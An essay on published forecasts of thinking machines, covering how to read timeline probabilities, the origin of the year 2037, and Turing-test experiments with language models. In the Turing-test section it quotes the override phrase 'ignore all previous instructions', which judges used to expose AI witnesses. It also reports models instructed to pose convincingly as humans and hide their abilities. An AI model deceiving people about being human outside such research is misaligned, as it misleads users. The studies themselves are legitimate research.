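# When Will AI Systems Think? Published Forecasts, Their Criteria, and the Estimate of 2037

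## What a forecast of thinking machines has to specify

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated level of ability. Most forecasters mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do about the full range of human cognitive work, though each defines it differently. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who proposed a conversational test of machine thinking, published an early forecast in 1950. Computer scientists, company heads, survey researchers and online forecasting communities have since named dates, including 2037, that range from a few years to more than a century away.

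A forecast that anyone can check has to give a date, an event that observers could agree has happened, and a probability that the event will happen by that date. "There is a 50% chance that a computer will beat the world chess champion by 1995" gives all three, and a reader in 1996 could have looked up the result. "Machines will think by 1995" gives a date but no probability, and observers could disagree about whether a machine thinks.

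### Naming the event

The event is the hardest part of a forecast to specify. In October 2026 Nathan Benaich, of the investment firm Air Street Capital, published that year's *State of AI Report*, a review with nine predictions for the next twelve months. The last is "AGI 2027". Benaich grades the old predictions each year, and fairly strictly. Of the previous ten, two came out right, five partly right and three wrong. But the AGI prediction has no definition to grade it against, as Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean commentary on the report, so Benaich could declare it right or wrong next autumn and nobody could show otherwise.

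*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute questions regularly. The panel consists of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The panelists estimate the chance that more than half of them will one day agree that such a system exists. The vote settles the matter even where the definition is open to argument, but it also means that the panelists are forecasting whether their colleagues will agree, as well as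 how the technology will develop.

In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord defends less sharply defined events. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can see and plan for from the valley, though once they are in the mist they cannot say at what step they entered it. A sharp definition can also distract the forecaster. If the event is "AI can replace 99% of fully remote jobs", the forecaster ends up worrying about the last 1%, which people might reserve for humans for legal or personal reasons that have little to do with the power of AI. This is a good defence of vague terms for planning but a poor one for scoring, because forecasts have to be scored during the transition to AGI, when Ord agrees the term works badly.

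Forecasters can also be predicting different stages of the same development. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes between when a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when people use it widely, and when it measurably changes the economy or society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across the sector. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the lag for AI may be much shorter, but a forecaster should still say which stage the date refers to.

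### Reading a probability curve

Suppose the event is that a company with no human staff reports an audited annual profit. At the end of 2026, a hypothetical forecaster has 100 percentage points to distribute, assigns a few to the possibility that the event never happens, and spreads the rest over the years ahead.

| Period | Chance that it first happens in this period | Chance that it has happened by the end of the period |
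|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 3% |
| 2028 | 7% | 10% |
| 2029 | 10% | 20% |
| 2030 | 8% | 28% |
| 2031 | 6% | 34% |
| 2032 | 5% | 39% |
| 2033 | 4% | 43% |
| 2034 | 4% | 47% |
| 2035 | 3% | 50% |
| 2036–2050 | 24% | 74% |
| 2051–2080 | 16% | 90% |
| After 2080 | 4% | 94% |
| Never | 6% | |

The last column is the cumulative probability, a running total of the column before it. Plotted by year, it forms a curve that climbs steeply around 2030, then gradually levels off at 94%. The curve reaches 10% at the end of 2028, 50% at the end of 2035 and 90% at the end of 2080. The forecaster therefore sees one chance in ten that the event happens by the end of 2028, and one chance in ten that it happens after 2080 or never. The period between the 10% and 90% dates is the 80% interval, which here is more than fifty years long.

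The median forecast is 2035, the date by which the cumulative probability reaches 50%. The modal forecast is 2029, the single most likely year and the only one with a probability of at least 10%. These forecasts are consistent, even though they are six years apart. The cumulative probability by the end of 2029 is only 20%, so the forecaster expects the most likely year to pass without the event. Modes usually come before medians in this field because the event cannot happen earlier than the present but could happen arbitrarily far in the future.

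*What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a short post on how people use such phrases, points out that the mean, or average, has no definite value if the forecaster allows any chance of "never". If we leave those cases out, the mean for the invented curve is in the early 2040s, assuming that arrivals after 2080 happen around 2100, and the median moves from 2035 to 2034. A point forecast is a single date without a probability or a range. This forecaster could honestly give 2029, 2035 or 2042 as a point forecast on the same day, and a listener couldn't tell which kind of number it was.

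Real curves have the same lopsided shape. Ord describes the forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, held in early 2026. It was for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The mode was 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord remarks that people who hear "four years" will take it to mean between three and five, but Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that such AI would arrive within the next year and another 10% that it would take more than 25 years.

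Confusing the mode with the median has already produced wrong headlines. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo's own group, the AI Futures Project, several newspapers compared the old modal year with newer medians or model outputs and reported the difference as a change of mind. Kokotajlo's median did move between April 2025 and January 2026, from 2028 to the end of 2030, but that shift of about two and a half years was smaller than the one reported.

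An "if" can shift a date as well. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median year of 2050 for AGI, but only on the assumption that it arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave 80%. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050. Their 75% date, 2065, becomes roughly 60% in the same way. An even chance with no "if" attached therefore falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (Multiplying medians from two separate questions is rough arithmetic, but the direction is certain.)

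The simplest remedy is to give two dates. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, AI Impacts recommends that even the briefest summary of a survey give one year by which the event is unlikely (20%) and another by which it is probable (80%).

### Performance, understanding and consciousness

Someone who asks when a program will really think may want to know when it will perform as well as a thinking person, when it will understand what it is doing, or when it will have conscious experience. People easily confuse the three because they normally occur together in humans.

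Performance is the easiest criterion to forecast because outsiders can observe it. Performance criteria include Turing's test, exam scores, and every definition of AGI in terms of jobs or tasks.

In 1980, the American philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument that performance does not establish understanding. *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets it out. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a locked room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to pass back correct answers. The people outside think the room contains a Chinese speaker, but Searle still understands no Chinese. He argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so running the program cannot be enough for understanding.

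Critics have attacked Searle's inference that the whole system does not understand Chinese because the man in it does not. The philosopher David Cole imagined that each neuron in a person's brain is conscious. Those neurons might find it absurd that together they understand English, since none of them does, but they would be wrong. If Cole's reply works, the man's ignorance of Chinese shows nothing about whether the system of man, rules and symbols understands it. The reply does not show that the system does understand, so it gives forecasters no test for understanding.

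Researchers who study today's large language models, the programs behind chatbots, have not settled on one either. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), "understanding" has no agreed rigorous definition, and the same machine may have it on one account and lack it on another. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) examines research on the models' inner workings and finds forms of internal organisation that could support a kind of understanding. This kind differs from human understanding because it relies on many dissimilar mechanisms running in parallel. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) similarly grants the models functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but denies them human-like understanding and consciousness. The date for functional understanding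 has arguably passed already, but nobody has said what observation would set the date for the human-like kind.

Consciousness here means subjective experience. There is something it is like to be a conscious system, as there is something it is like to see red or to be in pain. The arrival of conscious AI is hard for a forecaster to recognise because behavioural signs need checking against known cases, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes that no AI has been confirmed to be conscious. A forecast could therefore come true without anyone being able to score it.

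Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers in May 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). When asked for years, the researchers gave medians of 2030 for a 10% chance of AI with subjective experience, 2050 for 50% and 2100 for 90%. When asked for the probability by 2100, they gave a median of only 70%. The first format did not let anyone answer "never", which probably explains some of the difference and makes the 90% date hard to trust.

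In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 specialists a similar question early in 2025. The median answers were 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050, 65% by 2100 and 73% for it ever happening, so the medians never reach 90%. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably has too many people who find conscious computers likely or important. But they asked only about minds with at least roughly a human capacity for welfare, which some participants said lowered their estimates.

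The two surveys also show why a predicted date for human-level performance cannot be used as a predicted date for consciousness. Dreksler and colleagues asked which human-level abilities an AI could not have without subjective experience. No ability on their list drew a majority of the AI researchers, but most of the American public thought an AI would need experience to be a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book. Caviola and Saad's specialists gave a median chance of 27.5% that conscious machines will come before AGI. Understanding might be distinct from both performance and consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the possibility of a program that understands without being conscious, and of a robot that has a dog's consciousness but understands no language.

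Nearly all published timelines forecast performance. If "thinking machines by 2037" rests on one of these, it is a claim about what programs will be able to do and doesn't address whether they will be conscious.

### The spread of dates in late 2026

The forecast dates run from 2027 to 2050 and beyond. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts had said 2050 that spring. An older survey cited by Sarma and colleagues has a median of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Much of the spread comes from such differences in definition. Some of it comes from disagreement, since Lifland and colleagues require greater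 ability than the Forecasting Research Institute did and still expect AI to reach it sooner.

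## The year 2037 and the calculations behind it

The year 2037 falls inside that spread, but nobody appears to have published an argument that programs will first really think in that year. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* collects forecasts that come with substantial reasoning. Its 21 entries date from 1970 to 2015, and none is for 2037. The nearest dates are 2035 and 2040. In 1993, a writer named Eder arrived at 2035 by extrapolating computer hardware and human population growth. The journalist Kevin Drum and the computer scientist Richard Sutton each arrived at 2040, mainly from hardware trends.

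The year 2037 does appear in more casual sources. Shimabukuro (2025) collected chatbots' guesses about the "singularity", roughly the arrival of dominant, self-improving AI. Microsoft's Copilot gave 2032 to 2037 as its "best guesstimate", and another chatbot gave 2040, give or take ten years.

The year 2037 also appears as a forecast for when AI will prove new theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. According to a table in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, AI researchers surveyed in 2022 saw an even chance of this happening by 2037. Grace, Stewart and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023, and the forecast became 22 years, or about 2045 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). AI systems had reached the milestone by 2026, so both dates were far too late.

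The date of 2037 for thinking programs in general is an informal guess with no identifiable author. An essay from 1988 comes closest to deriving it, but the reader has to do the final addition.

### Waltz's calculation

David Waltz was a professor of computer science at Brandeis University and a senior scientist at Thinking Machines Corporation. The company built the Connection Machine, a computer with up to 65,536 small processors working at once. His essay "The Prospects for Building Truly Intelligent Machines" appeared in *Artificial Intelligence*, a 1988 special issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

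Waltz thought that building such a machine meant solving three problems. There was no science of cognition to guide how it should be organised. The software would be too large for any team to write by hand, so the machine would have to learn much of its structure from experience. The hardware of the day was far less powerful than a brain. Waltz expected hardware to be the easiest problem, and it was the only one he could put numbers on.

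He asked when $20 million, the price of the most expensive supercomputer in 1988, would buy a computer equal to a human brain. He relied on Jacob Schwartz of New York University, who had an article in the same issue, for an estimate of the brain's capacity. Schwartz started from 100 billion neurons, each with about 10,000 synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. He assumed that a neuron combines all its inputs about 100 times a second, and that this takes around 10 million elementary operations per second. Multiplying by the number of neurons gives 10^18 operations per second for the whole brain.

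Waltz compared this with his own company's product. One Connection Machine processed about 3.6 × 10^12 bits a second and cost $4 million. Five of them would cost the full $20 million and process 1.8 × 10^13 bits a second. He calculated that the brain processes four million times as much. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, was aiming for a thousandfold increase in computing power over ten years. At that pace, a four-millionfold increase would take 22 years. Waltz allowed about 25 and arrived at 2012.

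Memory took longer. Waltz put the brain's capacity at 4 × 10^16 bytes. A Connection Machine could hold 2 × 10^9 bytes, and that much memory cost about $1 million, so a brain's worth would have cost $20 trillion, roughly ten times the US national debt at the time. But the price of memory had been falling tenfold every five years for 35 years. To get from $20 trillion to $20 million, it had to fall by a factor of a million, which is six tenfold steps:

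6 steps × 5 years = 30 years, and 1987 + 30 = 2017.

The calculation starts from 1987, presumably when Waltz was writing. A machine needs both speed and memory, so the later date counts, and Waltz gave 2017 as the year when a computer with the potential to match human intelligence might exist.

That computer would know nothing. Waltz added that even with the right hardware and innate structure, it might need as long as people do, twenty years, to reach adult competence. Adding twenty years to 2017 gives 2037.

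Waltz never gave the year 2037, and most of what he wrote implies a later date. He expected the science, the gathering of knowledge and the software to take "well beyond 2017", and he thought more than one of the twenty-year experiments would probably be necessary. If a first machine started learning in 2017 and turned out badly, a second attempt of the same length would end in 2057. So 2037 follows only if everything except the learning is ready in 2017, the learning takes the full twenty years, and the first attempt works. Waltz gave no probability for any of this, and it would be wrong to call 2037 his median or even his forecast.

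### How the assumptions have fared

The size of the brain is the shakiest input. Schwartz warned that his estimates were uncertain by a factor of roughly 100. On Waltz's price trend a factor of 100 in memory is worth ten years, so the hardware date could be anywhere from 2007 to 2027, and the sum anywhere from 2027 to 2047. The memory figure looks high even on Schwartz's own premises. He counted 10^15 synapses and allowed one byte for the long-term strength of each and four for its short-term state. That makes 5 × 10^15 bytes, an eighth of what Waltz used, and would bring the date forward by four or five years. (Schwartz's stated totals are also larger than his figures per synapse imply.)

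A deeper problem with using these numbers is that Schwartz was estimating the computing rate needed to imitate the brain neuron by neuron. He remarked that a rate many orders of magnitude lower might be enough if somebody could discover the logical content of what the neurons were doing. A program need not copy the brain to perform as well as a person, so a machine could match human performance before the hardware date.

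Waltz assumed that computer speed would grow faster than it did, and Schwartz's article in the same issue of Daedalus gave readers reason to doubt him. Schwartz expected the largest supercomputers of the next decade to reach no more than about 10^12 operations per second, a millionth of his figure for the brain, whereas Waltz's thousandfold pace implied a four-thousandth by 1998. Schwartz was much closer. The American machine ASCI Red first passed 10^12 operations per second on the standard supercomputer benchmark at the end of 1996. Roadrunner passed 10^15 in 2008, and Frontier passed 10^18 in 2022. Each thousandfold step took between eleven and fourteen years, and Frontier cost about $600 million, thirty times Waltz's budget.

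Chips designed for AI do better because neural networks tolerate low-precision arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, can perform nearly 10^15 such operations per second and sold for around $30,000. A thousand of them reach Schwartz's 10^18 for about $30 million, and $20 million in 1988 was worth close to $50 million by 2022. These are peak speeds, and the price covers only the chips. Still, it is fair to say that the processing power Waltz wanted arrived about ten years late.

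Memory fell further behind his trend, which required a price of 50 cents a gigabyte in 2017. Ordinary computer memory sold for several dollars a gigabyte that year, so the 4 × 10^16 bytes he estimated for a brain would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. He was more accurate in a footnote, which predicted that disks would hold that much data at an affordable price well before 2017. By then disk space cost a few cents a gigabyte, or one or two million dollars for the full amount. But his date depended on working memory, which is much faster than disks.

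Of all Waltz's assumptions, the twenty years he allowed for learning have held up worst, so we can't correct his estimate just by adding a decade for the hardware and expecting an adult machine in the 2040s. He based the figure on an analogy with childhood and gave no reason why a machine should learn at a child's pace. A large language model trains on more text than a person could read in many lifetimes, and the main part of its training takes months, so developers can try again much sooner than if it took twenty years. Waltz himself noted that an intelligent machine could be cloned by copying its internal coding, so only one machine has to go through the learning.

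Waltz was often right about the method, and he went against the prevailing view. Most AI research in 1988 still relied on hand-written rules and on searching through possible solutions. Waltz saw no way to extend this approach to humanlike intelligence. He expected that people would teach the successful systems more than program them, and that these systems would run on hardware with very many processors. He also predicted that machines would learn fairly easily from encyclopedias and other texts. He was less accurate about where the learning could start. He thought a large, randomly connected system was very unlikely to learn the organisation of a whole mind, and that built-in sensory organisation was unavoidable. Language models begin training with random connection strengths, though within an architecture that engineers have designed, and they acquired much of their ability from text alone.

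His caution about software was reasonable at the time. In June 2017, the year by which he had expected the hardware to be available, the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum asked a range of technologists how far off human-level AI was. The article's headline, *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), sums up their answers. Cheap computing had not settled the question because a hardware trend does not show when somebody will find the right program. Several of the analyses that AI Impacts lists make the same criticism, including those by the philosopher David Chalmers and the researcher Luke Muehlhauser.

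Sutton was more open about the gap in his 2015 estimate. Like Waltz, he started with a date for the hardware and added a wait for the software, but he gave the software a 50% chance of following within a decade of sufficient hardware, which led him to a 50% chance by 2040. Later models of computing power also use biology as a yardstick and state probabilities. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model gave a median of 2050 in 2020, and Cotra moved it to 2040 in 2022, according to *When do experts think human-level AI will be created*, an article on AISafety.info.

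The 1988 calculation is therefore weak evidence for 2037. The hardware arrived later than the calculation assumed, and the learning period it assumed was far too long. These errors shift the date in opposite directions, so if machines do match people in 2037, the calculation will have been right by luck.

### The same year at 10%, 50% and 80%

In 2023 the year 2037 appeared in three forecasts that did give a probability. The probabilities could hardly have been further apart.

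The lowest figure comes from the survey by Grace and colleagues, whose respondents gave full automation of labour a 10% chance by 2037. Full automation meant that machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone chose to use them. Other respondents were asked about every task instead of every occupation (high-level machine intelligence), and they gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, the survey's median. So even within one survey, the chance given for 2037 depends on the question, at 10% for occupations and between 10% and 50% for tasks.

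In January 2023, eight forecasters from the group Samotsvety estimated when an AI would pass an adversarial Turing test, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine. In the table that Samotsvety (2023) published, the forecasters labelled F5 and F7 both have a median of 2037, meaning they gave a 50% chance that an AI would pass by then. The other six medians run from 2034 to 2060. F5 gave a 90% chance by 2075, while F7 did not reach 90% until 2250.

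The highest figure is 80%, from Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind. It is second-hand, from the forum version of the AISafety.info article, which reports that Legg gave this probability in 2023 for AGI "within 13 years (before 2037)". Legg's definition of AGI is fairly modest. In *System Two Safety*, a talk that December, Legg (2023) defined it as an agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do.

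Some of the gap between 10% and 80% comes from these definitions. A machine could do the cognitive tasks that people typically do and still be unable to replace every surgeon and electrician. To see how much the probability matters by itself, suppose that all three forecasts concern the same event, and that in each year from 2023 onwards, the event has the same chance p of happening if it hasn't happened already.

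The event fails to happen in any one year with probability 1 − p, so the chance that it has happened within t years is

1 − (1 − p)^t.

From 2023 to 2037 is 14 years, so for the survey (1 − p)^14 must equal 0.9, which makes the annual probability p about 0.75%. The median is the year when (1 − p)^t falls to one half. At 0.75% a year, that takes 92 years, which gives 2115. The same method gives the other two rows of the table.

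| Forecast | Chance by 2037 | Constant yearly chance | Median this implies | Median the forecaster stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, full automation of labour | 10% | 0.75% | about 2115 | 2116 |
| Samotsvety, forecasters F5 and F7 | 50% | 4.8% | 2037 | 2037 |
| Legg, as reported | 80% | 10.9% | about 2029 | 2028 |

On its own, the year "2037" could refer to an event that will probably happen before 2030 or to one that will probably not happen within the lifetime of any current adult. The implied median dates are 86 years apart.

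Legg's stated median is well documented. Fortune (2025) reports that Legg has long given 2028 as a "median forecast", and in September 2023 Henshall's profile for TIME still had Legg at even odds by that year. An 80% chance before 2037 fits with this closely. (If we count thirteen years instead of fourteen, the implied median moves a few months earlier.)

The match with the stated medians does not show that the yearly chance is constant. The middle row matches by construction, and the chance presumably rises and falls with investment, new methods and regulation. Still, assuming a constant chance does seem to work as a rough way to turn an early date into a median. The survey's 10% date of 2027 for high-level machine intelligence implies a median of about 2049, close to the stated 2047.

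The assumption of a constant chance works much less well for late dates. With a median of 2037, it gives 10% by 2025 and 90% by about 2070. F5's answers were close, at 2025 and 2075, but F7's were 2026 and 2250. F7 evidently thinks that if AI has not passed the test by the middle of the century, something has gone wrong that could delay it for a very long time or prevent it altogether. We cannot tell from a median of 2037 whether a forecaster's view is closer to F5's or F7's.

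A list of such dates can easily obscure the probability attached to each one. *AGI Predicted Dates*, a table from an online course, puts "2037" next to Legg's name and "2031" next to that of Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from its users. The entry for Legg mentions that his date carries an 80% probability, but the Metaculus date is a median. A reader who compares only the dates will conclude that Legg expects AGI six years later than the Metaculus users do, when his median is three years earlier than theirs.

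## Turing's test for thinking and his forecast for the year 2000

Each of those forecasters had to decide what would count as the event, and Alan Turing did so before he named a date. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) started from the question "Can machines think?" He argued that if "think" has its ordinary meaning, the way to answer is to hold an opinion poll, which he thought absurd, so he replaced the question with a game.

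In the original imitation game, a man and a woman sit out of sight and exchange typed messages with an interrogator, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Most researchers have since simplified the game to a machine and a person who both claim to be human, and "Turing test" now usually means this version.

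Typed messages hide the machine's body and voice, which Turing considered irrelevant, but let the interrogator ask about almost anything. His sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and an addition sum, which the witness gets wrong after thirty seconds. Turing took very seriously the objection that a machine might think so differently from us that it would lose the game, just as a man pretending to be a calculator would soon give himself away by being slow. A machine that fails may therefore still be thinking, and Turing wanted to draw a conclusion only about machines that pass.

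### The forecast and how it stood in 2000

Turing expected that in about fifty years, around 2000, people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 to play the imitation game well. He predicted that after five minutes of questions, an average interrogator would identify the players correctly no more than 70% of the time.

Turing measured storage in binary digits, so 10^9 is about 125 megabytes, some 6,000 times the capacity he gave for the Manchester computer of his day. The 70% is part of what he predicted, the upper limit on an interrogator's chance of identifying the machine correctly, and not his confidence in the forecast. He gave a date and a checkable criterion but no probability, writing only "I believe".

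Later in the paper, Turing made a rough calculation of the work needed to meet that date. He said he could write about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working for fifty years would produce 60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000, or about 1.1 billion digits, if they took no days off and threw nothing away. This is roughly the storage he thought the game required. The calculation shows that fifty years was feasible but doesn't explain why the work should take that long. Turing then looked for a faster method and suggested building a simple "child" machine and teaching it, much as Waltz would propose in 1988.

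Turing also predicted in the same paragraph that, by the end of the century, the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". This was a forecast about opinion, although he had earlier rejected an opinion poll as a way to settle whether machines can think.

Turing was almost exactly right about storage. An ordinary home computer in 2000 had 64 or 128 megabytes of working memory and a far larger disk. But nobody had written the program he predicted. The main public contest for such programs, the Loebner Prize, ran every year from 1991 to 2019. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) write in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* that its chatbots relied largely on scripted responses and lost track of the conversation when a question was open-ended. The philosopher James Moor concluded in 2001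 that the results of the 2000 contest had refuted Turing's forecast. Turing's prediction about language had also failed, since anyone who said in 2000 that computers think could still expect to be contradicted.

The date when a program first met Turing's criterion depends on how strictly we read it. In 2014 the organisers of a contest at the Royal Society in London announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed, because a third of the judges took it for a human after five minutes. Its programmers had presented it as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave the judges a reason to excuse its poor English and gaps in its knowledge. A third is enough to meet Turing's threshold, but there were only 30 judges, and few researchers were impressed. In 2023 more than 1.5 million people played an online game called "Human or Not?", and Rahimov and colleagues report that only 62% of those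 who talked to an AI recognised it. That is also below the 70% in Turing's forecast, though the conversations lasted two minutes and the players had no human to compare the AI with.

Turing later became more cautious. In a BBC radio discussion in 1952, he said that it would be at least a hundred years before a machine stood a chance in the test with no questions barred. He gave this date of 2052 or later two years after his forecast for 2000, but he never defined the two versions of the test precisely enough to compare them.

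### Language models in the imitation game

A machine first passed a controlled three-party test 75 years after Turing's paper. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) compared three language models with ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), added a longer experiment.

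The participants in the five-minute tests were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a human on one side of a split screen and an AI system on the other, then decided which was the human. Everyone played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

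They gave the models one of two prompts. The shorter one told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator it was human, and gave it the rules of the game and some recent news. The persona prompt also told the model to imitate an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often interrogators chose the AI as the human.

| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
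|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%, the rate expected if interrogators were guessing. This is much stricter than Turing's forecast, which required only 30%. Both models passed with the persona prompt. Without it, they failed among the undergraduates, but their overall rates of 36% and 38% would have met Turing's criterion. ELIZA came within three percentage points of that 30% on Prolific. A program that simple should not come so close, and I think this was due partly to the criterion and partly to the interrogators.

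A machine could also meet a 50% criterion if the interrogators weren't paying attention and guessed at random. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check for this. Interrogators picked out the human in 77% of the games against ELIZA, so they could tell the difference when it was large enough. Some of those who judged ELIZA to be the human had a reason, such as the one who wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude." GPT-4.5's 73% is harder to attribute to inattention, because random guessing would produce about 50%.

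Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new Prolific participants and conversations fixed at fifteen minutes. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. The conversations had almost three times as many messages as before, but interrogators still chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games and LLaMa in 56%. They chose ELIZA in 17%.

Rahimov and colleagues think such experiments are too easy for the machine to pass. They object that participants switched between the roles of interrogator and witness, played several rounds, and earned nothing extra for a correct answer. In their stricter version, the interrogator and the human witness worked together to expose the AI, and both received a bonus if they succeeded. Interrogators were right in 22 of 31 games (71%) when the model had a humanlike persona and in 27 of 29 (93%) when it did not. In a simpler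 two-minute version with one chat window, interrogators had been right 44% of the time with the persona and 68% without it.

The stricter conditions helped the interrogators, but the model was Llama 3.2 1B, which is hundreds of times smaller than the LLaMa that Jones and Bergen tested. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the best systems. If the interrogators had made one more mistake, even this small model would have met Turing's criterion. Rahimov and colleagues also describe an experiment with no time limit, in which interrogators identified GPT-4 Turbo 97% of the time, but that model is older than today's best systems.

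A newer model did well in longer games. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish. They had predicted that it would fail, because models see much less Finnish than English and because everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. In 36 games lasting 30 to 100 minutes, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. The games were less demanding than their length suggests, since each participant was judging and answering at once, and judges asked only about five questions on average. The sample is also small. If we count an undecided verdict as half right, the result is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 35% to 68%, a range entirely below Turing's 70%.

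The Finnish test also bears on the complaint that the models seemed human because of the researchers' prompt. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models could appear humanlike but were perhaps less able to work out what that would take. Segersven and Henttonen gave ChatGPT the description of the experiment that the human players received and had it write its own role prompt. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers. By May 2026, then, a model could work out for itself much of what Jones and Bergen had to spell out in their prompt.

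Turing's forecast for 2000 was about 25 years early if we require a controlled three-party test, and perhaps 14 years early if we accept that the chatbot Eugene Goostman passed. None of these experiments gave highly skilled judges hours to question the participants, which the adversarial versions favoured by forecasters do.

### What a pass shows

Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures how humanlike a system seems, which in 1950 looked much the same as intelligence. They do not conclude that the models think. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They did best when they said something bizarre or typed a command such as "ignore all previous instructions". They also tended to be right when they judged a witness human because it did *not* know something. To pass, a machine now has to hide some of its abilities, as Turing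 anticipated when he suggested that it would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic.

Slang helped the model in the Finnish games, but it does not fully explain the result. Judges who relied on language were wrong more often than right, mainly because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. Segersven and Henttonen argue that fluent conversation still takes more competence than the charge of "surface mimicry" allows, since the model has to respond sensibly to whatever a member of the community asks. An earlier test among rock climbers found a limit to this ability, where the model knew the climbers' slang and facts but could not talk convincingly about fear.

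An older objection would apply even if no judge could find such a limit. In 1949 the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson declared that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing replied that, taken strictly, this means the only way to know that a machine thinks is to be the machine. The same would be true of other people, but we usually follow what he called the "polite convention" that everyone thinks. He imagined an examiner questioning the sonnet-writing machine at length about its choices, such as "a summer's day" over "a spring day", and getting sensible answers throughout. He doubted that Jefferson would still call such a machine "an easy contrivance".

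Searle's Chinese room is a stronger objection because it describes a case where the answers are good but we seem to know that understanding is missing. The man in the room handles symbols by their form, not their meaning, and Searle holds that a computer running a program does nothing more.

Searle's argument applies equally to language models, which engineers train instead of writing their rules by hand, because the man in his Chinese room could do a model's arithmetic with pencil and paper. At one operation a second, he would need roughly 25,000 years to produce each word of LLaMa-3.1-405B's output. Searle's defenders consider the speed irrelevant, while his critics question how far we should trust our intuitions about a man working so slowly.

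Cole's example of the conscious neurons supports the systems reply, which holds that the man is only one part of the system, and the whole may understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head, perhaps outdoors. He would then contain the whole system, Searle argued, and still not understand Chinese.

Some critics reply that the man would then be running a second mind. If someone asks him in English where he grew up, he says Denver. If they ask in Chinese, he might follow the rules to produce an answer about a childhood in Shanghai without being able to read it. The two sets of answers express different memories and opinions, so his ignorance of Chinese is evidence only about the English speaker. Searle replied that the only reason to believe in this second mind is that it gives good answers, and the two sides already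 disagree about whether good answers are enough.

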